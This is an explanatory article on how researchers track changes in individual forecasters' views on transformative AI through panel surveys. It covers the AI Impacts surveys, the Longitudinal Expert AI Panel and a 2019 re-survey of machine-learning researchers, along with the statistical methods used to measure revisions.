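# Why forecasters change their views on transformative AI: evidence from panels that ask the same people again

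## Why ask the same forecasters twice?

*Transformative AI* means artificial intelligence that affects society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term is defined by that effect, not by a particular ability of a machine. Forecasters estimate when, or whether, it will arrive. Researchers have surveyed people about advanced AI since at least 2009, and in recent years the expected dates have moved much closer to the present. Most of the surveys went to a new group of respondents each time, so a change in the typical answer can mean that people changed their minds or that different people answered. Less of the evidence comes from asking the same people again.

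### What a forecast looks like and who gives it

Some forecasters name an arrival date, usually the year by which they think the event has a 50% chance of happening. Others give the probability that it will happen by a set date. Members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publish forecasts of the second kind about AI that could replace the best human AI researchers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had earlier put a 50% chance on such AI arriving before 2029. By November 2026, all the members thought it would likely arrive during 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

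Forecasters can also estimate how large the effect of AI will be without estimating exactly when it will happen. Forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale (TRS) ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, level 8 of the century, level 9 of the millennium and level 10 of the epoch.

Many surveys ask about AI's capabilities instead of its effects. The best-known capability they ask about is *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider feasibility, not adoption, to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage (such as sitting on a jury), and to assume that science continues without major disruption. HLMI and transformative AI may not arrive together, because an AI system might transform the economy without being general,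 as Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues point out in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

Respondents fall into a few groups. AI researchers know the technology, but few have any training in forecasting. Other experts include economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters are people selected for outstanding accuracy in forecasting tournaments, whatever the subject. Some projects also survey the general public.

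These groups differ in what they expect. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared earlier forecasts with about 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had mostly been a little too optimistic. A group's record on these near-term forecasts may not carry over to questions about the whole century. But because the groups differ, an average across forecasters depends on how many of each kind it includes.

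### Two ways to repeat a survey

In a *repeated cross-section*, researchers ask the same questions on several dates and draw a new sample each time. In a *panel*, they ask the same people each time. Each round of a panel is a *wave*.

When a survey draws new people each time, its average forecast can change even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose one camp of researchers expects HLMI in 2040, another expects it in 2080, and nobody ever switches. A survey team draws ten people and happens to reach three from the 2040 camp and seven from the 2080 camp, so the average forecast is 2068. Some years later, the team draws ten more people and reaches seven from the 2040 camp and three from the 2080 camp. The average is now 2052, which is 16 years earlier.

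With samples of ten, this is just bad luck. Larger samples make such luck rare, but they don't correct for a lasting change in who works in the field, who is invited or who replies.

The opposite can happen too. Here are four imaginary forecasters who answer the same question twice:

| Forecaster | First wave | Second wave | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2040 | 2060 | +20 |
| Ben | 2060 | 2040 | −20 |
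| Chen | 2050 | 2070 | +20 |
| Dora | 2070 | 2050 | −20 |
| Average | 2055 | 2055 | 0 |

Each of the four forecasters has moved by two decades, but the average and spread are unchanged because both waves contain the same four forecast years, given by different people. A team running cross-sectional surveys could reach this whole population both times and still find no change.

Two measures keep these cases apart. *Net change* is the average of all the individual changes, so rises and falls cancel. *Gross change* is the amount of individual movement regardless of direction. If $d_i$ is the change in person $i$'s answer and there are $n$ people, then

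$$\text{net} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \qquad\qquad \text{gross} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i|$$

For the four forecasters, net change is zero and gross change is 20 years. Gross change is always at least the size of the net change, and the two are equal only when everyone who moves goes in the same direction. A shift in the average of a fixed population therefore sets a minimum, but no maximum, for how much its members moved.

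### The AI Impacts surveys

The leading real case is a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first round, held in 2016. The team ran further rounds in 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions. Each time, it invited researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the 2023 round added three more conferences and a journal.

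| Survey | Venues | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Full automation of labor means that machines could carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. The two ideas sound nearly the same, but the dates forecast for them in 2023 are about 70 years apart, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. Researchers measuring a change of mind have to keep the wording the same, because a respondent who was asked about HLMI in one round and occupations in the next could seem to have changed their forecast by decades.

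The years in the table are not simple averages. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them estimated how likely the milestone was within a given number of years (the fixed-years framing), and the other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a given probability (the fixed-probabilities framing). The analysts fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. They then averaged the curves:

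$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is person $i$'s probability that HLMI is feasible by year $t$, and the headline year is when the average, $F(t)$, reaches 50%. So the 2023 result means that respondents' fitted probabilities for 2047 averaged about 50%. As in the invented example, that average can rise because people raise their probabilities or because people with higher probabilities join the sample.

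*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. Small changes in method can change the results. AI Impacts first published the 2022 figure as 2059, and the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) attributes the later move to 2060 to minor changes in code and data cleaning. An error of about a year hardly affects a fall of 13 years, but it matters much more for the difference between 2061 and 2060.

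Whether a forecaster has changed their mind also depends on whether they think in calendar dates or in years from now. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* noted that the expected date had barely moved since 2016, while the wait had shrunk from 45 years to 37. A respondent who answered "40 years" in both 2016 and 2022 would have repeated the same number but implied a date six years later.

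### What the venue check can and cannot establish

The forecast date for HLMI fell from 2060 to 2047 within about fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. In the same round, the team also tripled the number of venues. If researchers at the added venues had always expected HLMI sooner, including them would by itself have made the date earlier.

Grace and colleagues checked this by splitting the 2023 sample by publication venue. About 58% of participants had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the original venues, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample. The dates for full automation of labor differed by roughly six years between the original and added venues, whereas the overall forecast had moved 48 years earlier since 2022.

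Rough arithmetic shows that the alternative explanation fits badly. If we treat the HLMI aggregate as a simple average and suppose that NeurIPS and ICML authors had stayed at 2060, the remaining 42% would have needed an average of about 2029 to bring the aggregate down to 2047. A 31-year gap between the two groups would have been hard to miss.

Other known differences between respondents are also too small to explain the shift. Researchers who took their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the rest. Even if their share of the sample had gone from none to all, a simple average would have moved by only 11 years, and the actual change in their share was nowhere near that large. The shift appears under both framings. The fixed-years framing reliably produces later dates, yet the 2023 forecast under it was 34 years, still sooner than the 37 years from both framings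 combined in 2022.

Low reply rates leave a little more room for doubt, since only 17% of the people invited in 2022 took part, and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023 and found some groups underrepresented, among them women, industry researchers and highly cited authors, but no sign of a strong bias. A comparison within one year cannot rule out a change in the mix of respondents between the two years. Still, that mix would have had to change remarkably to produce a 13-year shift in so short a time, so a good number of researchers probably did revise their forecasts.

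The check can't identify those researchers, because it holds the venues constant but not the people. Authors qualified by having published in the previous year, so even the NeurIPS and ICML part of the 2023 sample was a new draw, with some newcomers and without some earlier authors. Using answers in the fixed-probabilities framing, the team found that the difference in HLMI dates was very unlikely to be due to chance ($p = .0001$). But that test compared two groups of respondents and didn't track individuals. On a simple average, its result fits equally well whether every researcher's date moved 13 years earlier or a quarter of them moved 52 years earlier and the rest did not change.

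Grace and colleagues mention that many researchers had taken earlier rounds, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods (2025), Grace writes that some respondents presumably remember doing so. But the published forecast dates combine everyone's answers in a round, so they don't show whether repeat respondents changed their views.

The small change between 2016 and 2022 is harder to interpret than the fall that followed. A one-year difference in the HLMI date might mean that researchers kept their views, that many moved in opposite directions, or that newcomers with later dates offset veterans who had come to expect HLMI sooner. Other answers from the same rounds suggest that opinion did change. The date for full automation of labor was 28 years later in 2022 than in 2016. Of 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, 15 had later dates in the newer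 rounds.

AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024 with 1,580 respondents. It summed up the expected arrival of advanced AI as "sooner than we thought" in the headline of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. This round, too, surveyed researchers who publish at top venues instead of returning to a fixed group, so it extends the trend but doesn't show whose views changed.

The 13-year shift in the group's forecast does not mean that a typical expert moved 13 years, though readers of these surveys easily assume it does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, cites the shift as part of a wider movement of expert forecasts toward earlier dates. It finds that prediction markets and models based on computing power are moving the same way, which makes it less likely that the shift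 is an accident of one survey's sampling. The review's account is sound as a description of the forecasts taken together.

### What only a panel can answer

To learn how individual experts change their views, researchers have to survey the same people again. In 2019, a team did this with some of the machine-learning researchers from the 2016 survey. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does it on a larger scale, with monthly surveys. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes LEAP as a three-year project covering experts, superforecasters and the public.

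Linking each person's answers across two waves lets researchers tell whether the results changed because people changed their minds or because different people answered. Researchers can also compare those who changed their forecasts with those who didn't, by profession, experience or initial forecast. And they can measure how far each person moved, which shows whether nearly everyone shifted a little or a few people shifted a lot.

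It takes at least three waves to find out whether the same people keep changing their forecasts. If Ana moves her date earlier at every wave, she may be following the evidence in small steps, or she may be reacting to it too slowly each time. If she moves it 20 years earlier in the second wave and back again in the third, the changes may reflect little more than the difficulty of putting a number on something so uncertain.

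## How are the same forecasters tracked from one survey wave to the next?

A panel survey needs people who will keep answering and a way to compare each person's answers across waves. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make forecasts, designed LEAP to meet both needs and launched it in June 2025. LEAP is a good example to follow step by step because the institute has published its procedures in detail.

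### Recruiting and paying the panel

The LEAP team began with lists of the experts policymakers would be most likely to consult. These included top-cited AI researchers, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at think tanks. The team also asked each invitee to recommend two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with.

According to the project's white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys. Of these, 119 worked in policy, 76 in computer science, 76 in industry and 68 in economics. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

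Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 experts on the lists joined, compared with 60 of the 67 superforecasters invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how best to use resources to improve the world, made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, while staff at leading AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. The team gives underrepresented groups more weight to correct for this, which hardly changes its main results. But weighting can correct only for traits the team has recorded. If people who like revising their forecasts are also more willing to join a forecasting panel, LEAP will overstate how much experts in general revise.

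Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of 12 surveys, or about $167 per survey. Superforecasters earn half as much, and members of the public get $8 per survey. Each survey has five or six forecasting questions. The median expert spends 44 minutes on it, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. The timer stops when someone leaves the page, even to look something up, so the real times are probably longer.

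There are also prizes for accuracy, but these can't apply to the question about the Technological Richter Scale (TRS), because a technology's place on that scale is a matter of judgment. For that question, the team instead offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful written reasons.

### Asking the same question again

The TRS question asks for the probability that AI's effect on society will be at each level from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040. Each level comes with examples, from a leading brand of windshield wipers at level 5 to the rise of humans at level 10. These examples also have to stay the same between waves. If the team replaced electricity with the smartphone at level 8, many people would move their forecasts up the scale even if their expectations of AI hadn't changed.

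Background information can cause the same problem. When LEAP asked how many American work hours generative AI would assist, panelists saw an estimate of 2% for the current share. A later version of the underlying study put it at about 4%. If the team shows the newer figure next time, some forecasts may rise just because the starting point is higher. If the team keeps the old figure, it will be giving panelists information it knows is out of date.

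The LEAP team sees being able to improve its questions over time as an advantage of a long project, but answers to a rewritten question can't be compared with earlier ones. The team dropped one early question, about AI in school lessons, because forecasters had understood it in opposite ways. If it asked a clearer version, it would have to start a new series of answers.

Survey teams have to compromise on how long to wait before repeating a question. After a few weeks, people may remember their old answer and repeat it to seem consistent. After several years, many will have left, and so much will have happened that it is hard to say what changed the minds of those who remain. LEAP's monthly surveys mostly cover new topics, and the team plans to ask its recurring questions once a year. It repeated the TRS question a little early, after nine months.

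Panelists also answer at different times within a wave. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that Wave 8 ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One topic was the time horizon of AI models, which is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. When the survey opened, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published a result of just over three hours for a new model. Only panelists who answered in the last few days could have known about it.

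### Linking answers when people leave or join

LEAP panelists enroll once and answer every survey on the same platform, which makes their answers easy to link. Building a panel from a past survey is harder. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that, of the 352 machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey, only 49 gave HLMI forecasts in 2019 that could be matched with their earlier ones, and 41 gave matched forecasts of nearer milestones. With so few matched forecasts, individual changes are hard to test.

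Attrition, the loss of panel members between waves, can be fast even in a survey planned as a panel. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) surveyed American adults about the economy every 28 days. It had 1,999 respondents in September, 1,399 in October and 1,036 in November. About half of the original group, 1,034 people, answered all the main questions in all three waves. Respondents earned 60 or 80 cents per survey and were recruited through the same online platform as LEAP's public sample. That sample shrank by only about 4% between its second and third waves, compared with 26% in the consumer survey. LEAP's higher pay may have helped, but LEAP had also chosen people who had stuck with demanding projects before.

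Among LEAP's experts, the number of completed surveys fell by 23% from Wave 1 to Wave 2, but by only 4% from Wave 2 to Wave 3. These figures can understate departures, because late joiners replace some of the people who leave. Late joiners count toward a wave's average forecast, but they have no earlier answer to compare it with. Panelists who skip a few surveys and come back are less of a problem, because they only need to have completed the waves being compared. The team compared Waves 1 and 8 using the 264 experts and superforecasters who had completed both.

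Attrition matters most when the people who leave would have changed their forecasts differently from those who stay. Suppose a third of a panel leaves, and 30% of the remaining members make a large revision. The share of the original panel whose views changed that much could be anywhere from 20%, if nobody who left had such a change, to 53%, if all of them did. Researchers can compare the first-wave answers of those who left and those who stayed. Similar answers are reassuring, but they don't show how the views of those who left developed afterward.

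Careless respondents can also distort the results, because someone who types arbitrary numbers in both waves will often seem to have changed their mind a lot. The LEAP team excludes people who average less than 15 minutes per survey and also write fewer than 10 words per explanation. It requires both because some experts finish quickly for good reasons, such as skipping questions on which they have inside information. After three waves, this rule had removed two experts and 35 members of the public.

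Taking part can also change people's views, an effect that survey researchers call *panel conditioning*. LEAP members think about AI forecasts every month and can compare their answers with the published results. After nine months, they may revise their forecasts differently from experts who never joined.

### Turning probabilities into one number

A TRS forecast consists of six probabilities, one for each level, that add up to 100%. To reduce them to one number, analysts multiply each level by its probability and add up the results. This gives the *expected level*:

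$$E = \sum_{k=5}^{10} k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the person's probability for level $k$. Take an imaginary panelist, Ella. In the first wave, she puts 10% on level 6, 30% on level 7, 35% on level 8, 20% on level 9 and 5% on level 10. Her expected level is

$$0.6 + 2.1 + 2.8 + 1.8 + 0.5 = 7.8$$

In the second wave, she takes five percentage points from each of levels 6 and 7 and adds five to each of levels 9 and 10. Her expected level is now

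$$0.3 + 1.75 + 2.8 + 2.25 + 1.0 = 8.1$$

Her change is therefore +0.3. It may look small, but she has doubled her probability that AI will be an epoch-defining technology.

Analysts can also record the *modal level*, the level a person gives the highest probability. Ella's is level 8 both times. The table adds two more imaginary panelists, Farid and Hana, and shows all probabilities in percent.

| Panelist and wave | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Expected level | Modal level |
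|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ella, first | 0 | 10 | 30 | 35 | 20 | 5 | 7.80 | 8 |
| Ella, second | 0 | 5 | 25 | 35 | 25 | 10 | 8.10 | 8 |
| Farid, first | 0 | 0 | 36 | 34 | 30 | 0 | 7.94 | 7 |
| Farid, second | 0 | 0 | 34 | 36 | 30 | 0 | 7.96 | 8 |
| Hana, first | 10 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 7.10 | 8 |
| Hana, second | 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 25 | 25 | 8.65 | 8 |

Farid moves two percentage points from level 7 to level 8. His expected level rises by only 0.02, but his modal level rises from a technology of the decade to a technology of the century. Hana's modal level doesn't change, although she has gone from thinking that AI might turn out to be fairly minor to giving even odds that it will be at least a technology of the millennium. Her expected level rises by 1.55. Anyone who tracked only modal levels would conclude that only Farid had changed his mind.

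The expected level also has weaknesses. It treats every step on the scale as equal, but Silver's scale is roughly logarithmic, like earthquake magnitude, so the step from level 9 to 10 represents a much bigger difference in effect than the step from 7 to 8. It also hides uncertainty, because someone who is sure of level 8 has the same expected level as someone who gives even odds to levels 6 and 10.

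### When the deadline moves with the survey

LEAP's TRS question always refers to the end of 2040. Many older surveys asked about the next 10, 20 and 50 years, so "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in a 2016 survey and by 2039 in a 2019 survey. A person who gave the same probability both times had therefore become slightly more skeptical, because the second deadline was three years later.

Analysts can deal with this by fitting the kind of gamma curve that AI Impacts used. Suppose a researcher in 2016 gives HLMI a 5% chance of arriving within 10 years, 20% within 20 years and 60% within 50 years. The curve has two adjustable parameters, $a$ for its shape and $b$ for its scale. One way to fit it is to choose the values that minimize

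$$\sum_{i=1}^{3}\left(F(t_i; a, b) - p_i\right)^2$$

where $F(t_i; a, b)$ is the curve's probability that HLMI arrives within $t_i$ years and $p_i$ is the researcher's answer. For these three answers, the best curve reaches 50% after about 41 years, in 2057. If the researcher gives the same answers in 2019, the curve has the same shape but starts three years later, so the date becomes 2060.

The curve also shows what someone would say later if their view had not changed. On the 2016 curve, the chance of HLMI by 2039 is about 23%, even after allowing for the three years in which it didn't arrive. So when asked about the next 20 years, this researcher could answer 20% in 2016 and 23% in 2019 without having changed their mind.

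Fitted dates are least reliable for skeptics. Suppose a person gives HLMI a 20% chance within 50 years. On an exponential curve, the simplest gamma curve, their chance reaches 50% in about 155 years. If they raise the 20% to 25%, that date moves about 35 years earlier, to about 120 years away. Both dates are far beyond anything the survey asked about.

For many numerical questions, such as AI's share of electricity use, LEAP asks directly for a middle forecast, a value with a 25% chance of being too high and one with a 25% chance of being too low. The team also fits curves to these answers to estimate the full range of outcomes each person has in mind. But it can tell whether someone's middle forecast has changed by comparing their answers from two waves, without fitting a curve.

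Researchers can sometimes compare forecasts from different waves even when the deadline moves with each wave. The University of Waterloo's *The tournament* describes a tournament in which experts, superforecasters and ordinary people made forecasts in the springs of 2022, 2023 and 2024, each time looking one, two and twenty years ahead. The two-year forecasts from 2022 and the one-year forecasts from 2023 both refer to 2024, so researchers can compare them directly. They can't do this with the twenty-year forecasts, which refer to 2042, 2043 and 2044.

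### Summarizing the changes

Once every matched respondent has a change score, researchers have to summarize them. Imagine ten panelists whose expected levels change by these amounts:

−1.2, −0.4, −0.1, 0, 0, +0.1, +0.3, +0.8, +1.4, +2.1

The mean change is +0.3, but the median change is +0.05, because a few big rises pull up the mean while most people's forecasts hardly change. If the same people answer both waves, the mean change equals the change in the group's average, so researchers could calculate it without knowing who gave which answer. They need linked answers to find the median individual change or to count the people whose forecasts changed a lot.

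That count depends on what researchers call a long way. For the same ten panelists:

| A revision is large if it is more than | Share making a large revision |
|---|---|
| 0.25 levels | 60% |
| 0.5 levels | 40% |
| 1 level | 30% |
| 1.5 levels | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's report on Wave 8 separates participants who moved by more than one level from everyone else. This threshold is high enough to exclude a panelist who moves half of their probability from level 7 to level 9, since that raises their expected level by exactly one. The 74% of participants who stayed within one level may therefore include many who changed their minds in ways they would consider important.

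The ends of the scale also limit who can cross the threshold. Because level 10 is the maximum, someone who starts above 9 cannot rise by more than one level. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by publishing the whole distribution of changes, or at least the results for several thresholds.

A table of moves between categories gives a fuller picture. Here are the modal levels of 100 imaginary panelists:

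| First wave | Level 7 in second wave | Level 8 in second wave | Level 9 in second wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 7 | 18 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| Level 8 | 8 | 30 | 7 | 45 |
| Level 9 | 2 | 8 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 28 | 48 | 24 | 100 |

The totals for each level differ by no more than three people between the waves, but 37 people switched levels, 19 upward and 18 downward. Some of them may, like Farid, have moved only a point or two of probability, so it helps to read such a table alongside the changes in expected level.

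### When a changed answer is a corrected mistake

Suppose a panelist means to forecast 3.5% growth in gross domestic product (GDP) but types 35. If they enter 3.5 in the next wave, they will seem to have lowered their forecast by 31.5 percentage points, though their view hasn't changed.

Researchers who surveyed economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public about AI's economic effects checked for such mistakes before analyzing the answers. Respondents gave an overall forecast for each outcome, plus separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The overall forecast should fall between the lowest and highest of these. For example, an overall forecast of 5% GDP growth contradicts forecasts of 2%, 2.5% and 4% for the three scenarios. The researchers also checked for implausible values, such as annual GDP growth above 30%, and for unemployment and job shares that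 added up to more than 100%.

The team emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers failed a check, explained the problem and invited them to review their forecasts. It told them to keep any answer that reflected what they believed. Afterward, it excluded forecasts only if the overall figure still lay outside the range of the separate ones. For GDP growth, this reduced the number of economists from 69 to 64. The public sample fell from 401 to 261, partly because the team hadn't given its members a chance to fix their answers. The group results changed little, with economists' median forecast for growth by 2030 under rapid progress going from 3.5% to 3.3%.

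In a panel, a correction like this replaces the mistaken answer from the same wave, and researchers measure changes of belief from the corrected answer to the next wave's forecast. Similarly, LEAP gives people a short time to edit their answers and uses only the final version.

It isn't always clear whether an edit corrects a mistake. One of the economic survey's checks flagged respondents who expected faster AI progress to push an outcome in the opposite direction from what more than 85% of the sample expected. Such an answer could be a slip or a considered minority opinion. These respondents would learn from an email explaining the check that most people disagreed with them, and some might then move toward the majority. A team that ran this check in only one wave could mistake the effect of its email for a change in expert opinion.

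Written reasons help settle doubtful cases. LEAP asks for them with every forecast, and its experts write an average of 92 words each time. If someone compares AI to electricity but puts most of their probability on level 6, they have probably misread the scale. If they explain in the next wave that a particular result surprised them, a changed forecast is more likely to reflect a real change of mind. Even a carefully explained forecast can be partly arbitrary, because the same person might pick a slightly different number on another day. Sarma and colleagues suggest that LEAP's repeated questions may help separate this noise from genuine updating.

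## Did machine-learning researchers change their forecasts between 2016 and 2019?

In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and six colleagues wrote to all 352 machine-learning researchers who had taken the 2016 survey and asked for their forecasts again. They knew of no earlier study that had asked the same people twice for forecasts of AI progress. The group's date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076. But with only 49 matched forecasts, the shift could be due to chance. The result also depends on whether the survey asked people for years or for probabilities.

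### Who answered again

*Forecasting AI Progress*, the team's paper, reports that 84 of the 352 researchers (24%) replied. Excluding incomplete or unusable answers left 49. People with undergraduate degrees from Asia made up 14% of those who replied and 29% of those who didn't, while people with American degrees made up 28% and 15%. Respondents and non-respondents hardly differed in gender or career stage, and both groups averaged about 2,700 citations.

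Grace and colleagues found that researchers educated in Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, so their loss from the panel may be part of the reason its 2016 date, 2062, was already four years later than the date for the whole 2016 sample. Their loss can't explain the panel's move from 2062 to 2076, because the same 49 people gave both sets of answers. But if researchers educated in Asia revised their forecasts differently from the rest, the panel's answers would show little of that difference.

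### From 2062 to 2076

Zhang's team, like AI Impacts, fitted a gamma curve to each person's three answers. AI Impacts then averaged the curves, while Zhang's team drew a single curve using the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter. Zhang's method gives a date of 2058 for the whole 2016 sample, compared with 2061 from averaging.

The method's main advantage is that a few extreme answers have little effect on medians, but the combined curve may not resemble anyone's forecast. Suppose three researchers' curves have shapes of 2, 4 and 6 and scales of 30, 10 and 20. They reach a 50% chance of HLMI after about 50, 37 and 113 years, so the middle forecast is 50 years. The combined curve uses the median shape, 4, and the median scale, 20, and reaches 50% after 73 years. The panel's 14-year shift is therefore not an average of 49 individual changes, and the typical member's forecast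 may have moved by more or less than that.

The whole curve moved later, and its far end moved the most:

| Chance of HLMI | Panel's date in 2016 | Panel's date in 2019 | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2037 | 2042 | +5 |
| 50% | 2062 | 2076 | +14 |
| 90% | 2105 | 2134 | +29 |

Three of those years are the time between the surveys. Measured from each survey, the wait for a 50% chance grew by 11 years, from 46 to 57.

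The team used a randomization test to check whether the difference could be due to chance. If the year of the survey made no difference to the answers, the labels "2016" and "2019" would be interchangeable, so the team could shuffle them thousands of times and count how often the two curves ended up at least as far apart as the real ones. That happened about 10% of the time when distance was measured as the area between the curves, and about 11% when it was measured as the widest vertical gap. Both figures are above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The result is weak evidence of a change, but it doesn't show that forecasts stayed the same, because a test with only 49 panelists could easily miss a real shift of a decade.

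The team also surveyed a new sample of researchers who had published at the NeurIPS and ICML conferences in 2018. Their date was 2060, close to the 2016 sample's 2058, and the paper presents this as a sign of stable opinion. However, the new sample answered a question that defined HLMI differently, as machines that can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. That looks easier to achieve than the 2016 definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people, so it probably produced earlier dates. If so, researchers in 2019 would have given a date later than 2060 under the 2016 definition. The panel members, who answered the 2016 wording both times, also moved to a later date.

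### Asking for years and asking for probabilities

Each panel member also had the same framing in both surveys. In the fixed-probabilities framing, 27 people answered in years, and in the fixed-years framing, 22 people answered in probabilities. The paper's supplementary tables show the two groups separately:

| Question | Median answer in 2016 | Median answer in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 17 | 20 |
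| Years until a 50% chance | 47 | 40 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 97 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 2% | 1% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 4% |
| Chance within 40 years | 22% | 10% |

Among the people who answered in years, the median wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by seven years, which moved the date from 2063 to 2059. But their median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance were both six years later in 2019 than in 2016. The averages are uninformative because a few people gave enormous numbers. The average wait for a 90% chance was 11,315 years in 2016 and 625 years in 2019.

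Among the people who answered in probabilities, the median chance given to HLMI within 20 years fell by more than half, as did the median chance within 40 years. The deadlines were three years later in the second survey, so the real change was a little larger than these figures show.

The team tested each group with a version of the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two answers to the same question. Suppose five people's probabilities change by −12, −8, −5, +3 and −1 percentage points. The test ranks these changes by size, ignoring the signs, from 1 for the smallest to 5 for the largest. The ranks of the four falls add up to 13, while the one rise has a rank of 2. If people had no tendency to move either way, the two totals would usually be closer. Because the test uses ranks, a single answer of 10,000 years can't outweigh everyone else's. The team's version also accounts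 for each person giving three related answers.

People who answered in years showed no sign of systematically lengthening or shortening their predicted waits (p = 0.86). For people who answered in probabilities, the test gave a p-value of 0.026, meaning that a result at least this lopsided would occur less than 3% of the time if they had no tendency to move in either direction.

That second result is only suggestive. The team ran one test for each framing, and the simplest correction for running two tests lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.025, so the p-value of 0.026 is just above it. The results also don't establish that one group changed its mind and the other didn't, because rough arithmetic suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this wide between them about one time in ten.

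The difference in level between the framings is much better established. People who answer in probabilities consistently give later forecasts than people who answer in years. *2022 AI expert survey results* (Stein-Perlman, 2022) reports waits of 46 years for the first group and 29 years for the second in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found waits of 34 and 17 years, so the wording alone doubled the wait. The 2019 team found the same pattern in its new sample, but the effect there isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

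In 2019, the median panel member who answered in years gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the median member who answered in probabilities gave it a 10% chance. The original survey had assigned the two question formats at random, so the groups should have started with similar views. But only 27 and 22 people remained in them, so some of the gap may reflect who happened to be in each group.

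No one has established why the framing matters so much, or why it would affect how far people revise. The two versions may measure different parts of a person's forecast. The fixed-years questions stop at 40 years, so if researchers had grown more doubtful about the next few decades but kept roughly the same middle date, their probabilities would fall sharply while their answers about a 50% chance stayed about the same. The other group's 10% date moved from 2033 to 2039, which fits this explanation. Rounding could also contribute. People forecasting in years often give round numbers such as 20, 50 or 100, so a modest change of mind may not change their answer.

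Curve fitting then magnifies the fall in probabilities, as it tends to with skeptical forecasts. A gamma curve fitted to the 2016 median answers of 2%, 10% and 22% reaches 50% after about 85 years, in about 2100. One fitted to the 2019 answers of 1%, 4% and 10% takes about 155 years, until about 2175. The 14-year shift in the panel's headline date therefore depends a good deal on how the analysts extend skeptics' answers into the next century.

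The supplementary tables give averages and medians for each wave, but not the spread of individual changes in HLMI forecasts, so they don't show how many of the 49 made large changes or how many changed in each direction.

### Did nearer milestones move closer?

The 2016 survey had also covered narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and beating professional testers at Atari games. Zhang's team found that its new sample expected 13 of 18 milestones sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The forecast date for a 50% chance that AI would write a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam Competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved from 2060 to 2031. Researchers seemed to be growing more optimistic about particular tasks without expecting HLMI any sooner.

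This result depends partly on how the curves are averaged. When the team used AI Impacts' method, only 7 of the 18 milestones moved closer. Both methods show shifts of more than a decade for the bestseller, the Putnam Competition and theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. But in the later AI Impacts rounds, most of the 18 had moved further away since 2016, so there is little sign of a general move closer.

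The team had also changed the question. In 2016, researchers estimated when a milestone would be feasible, meaning a leading lab could reach it within a year if it chose to. In 2019, they estimated when someone would have achieved it and made it public, which can only happen later. An earlier date in 2019 therefore points to a real change of view, whereas a later date could just reflect the stricter wording.

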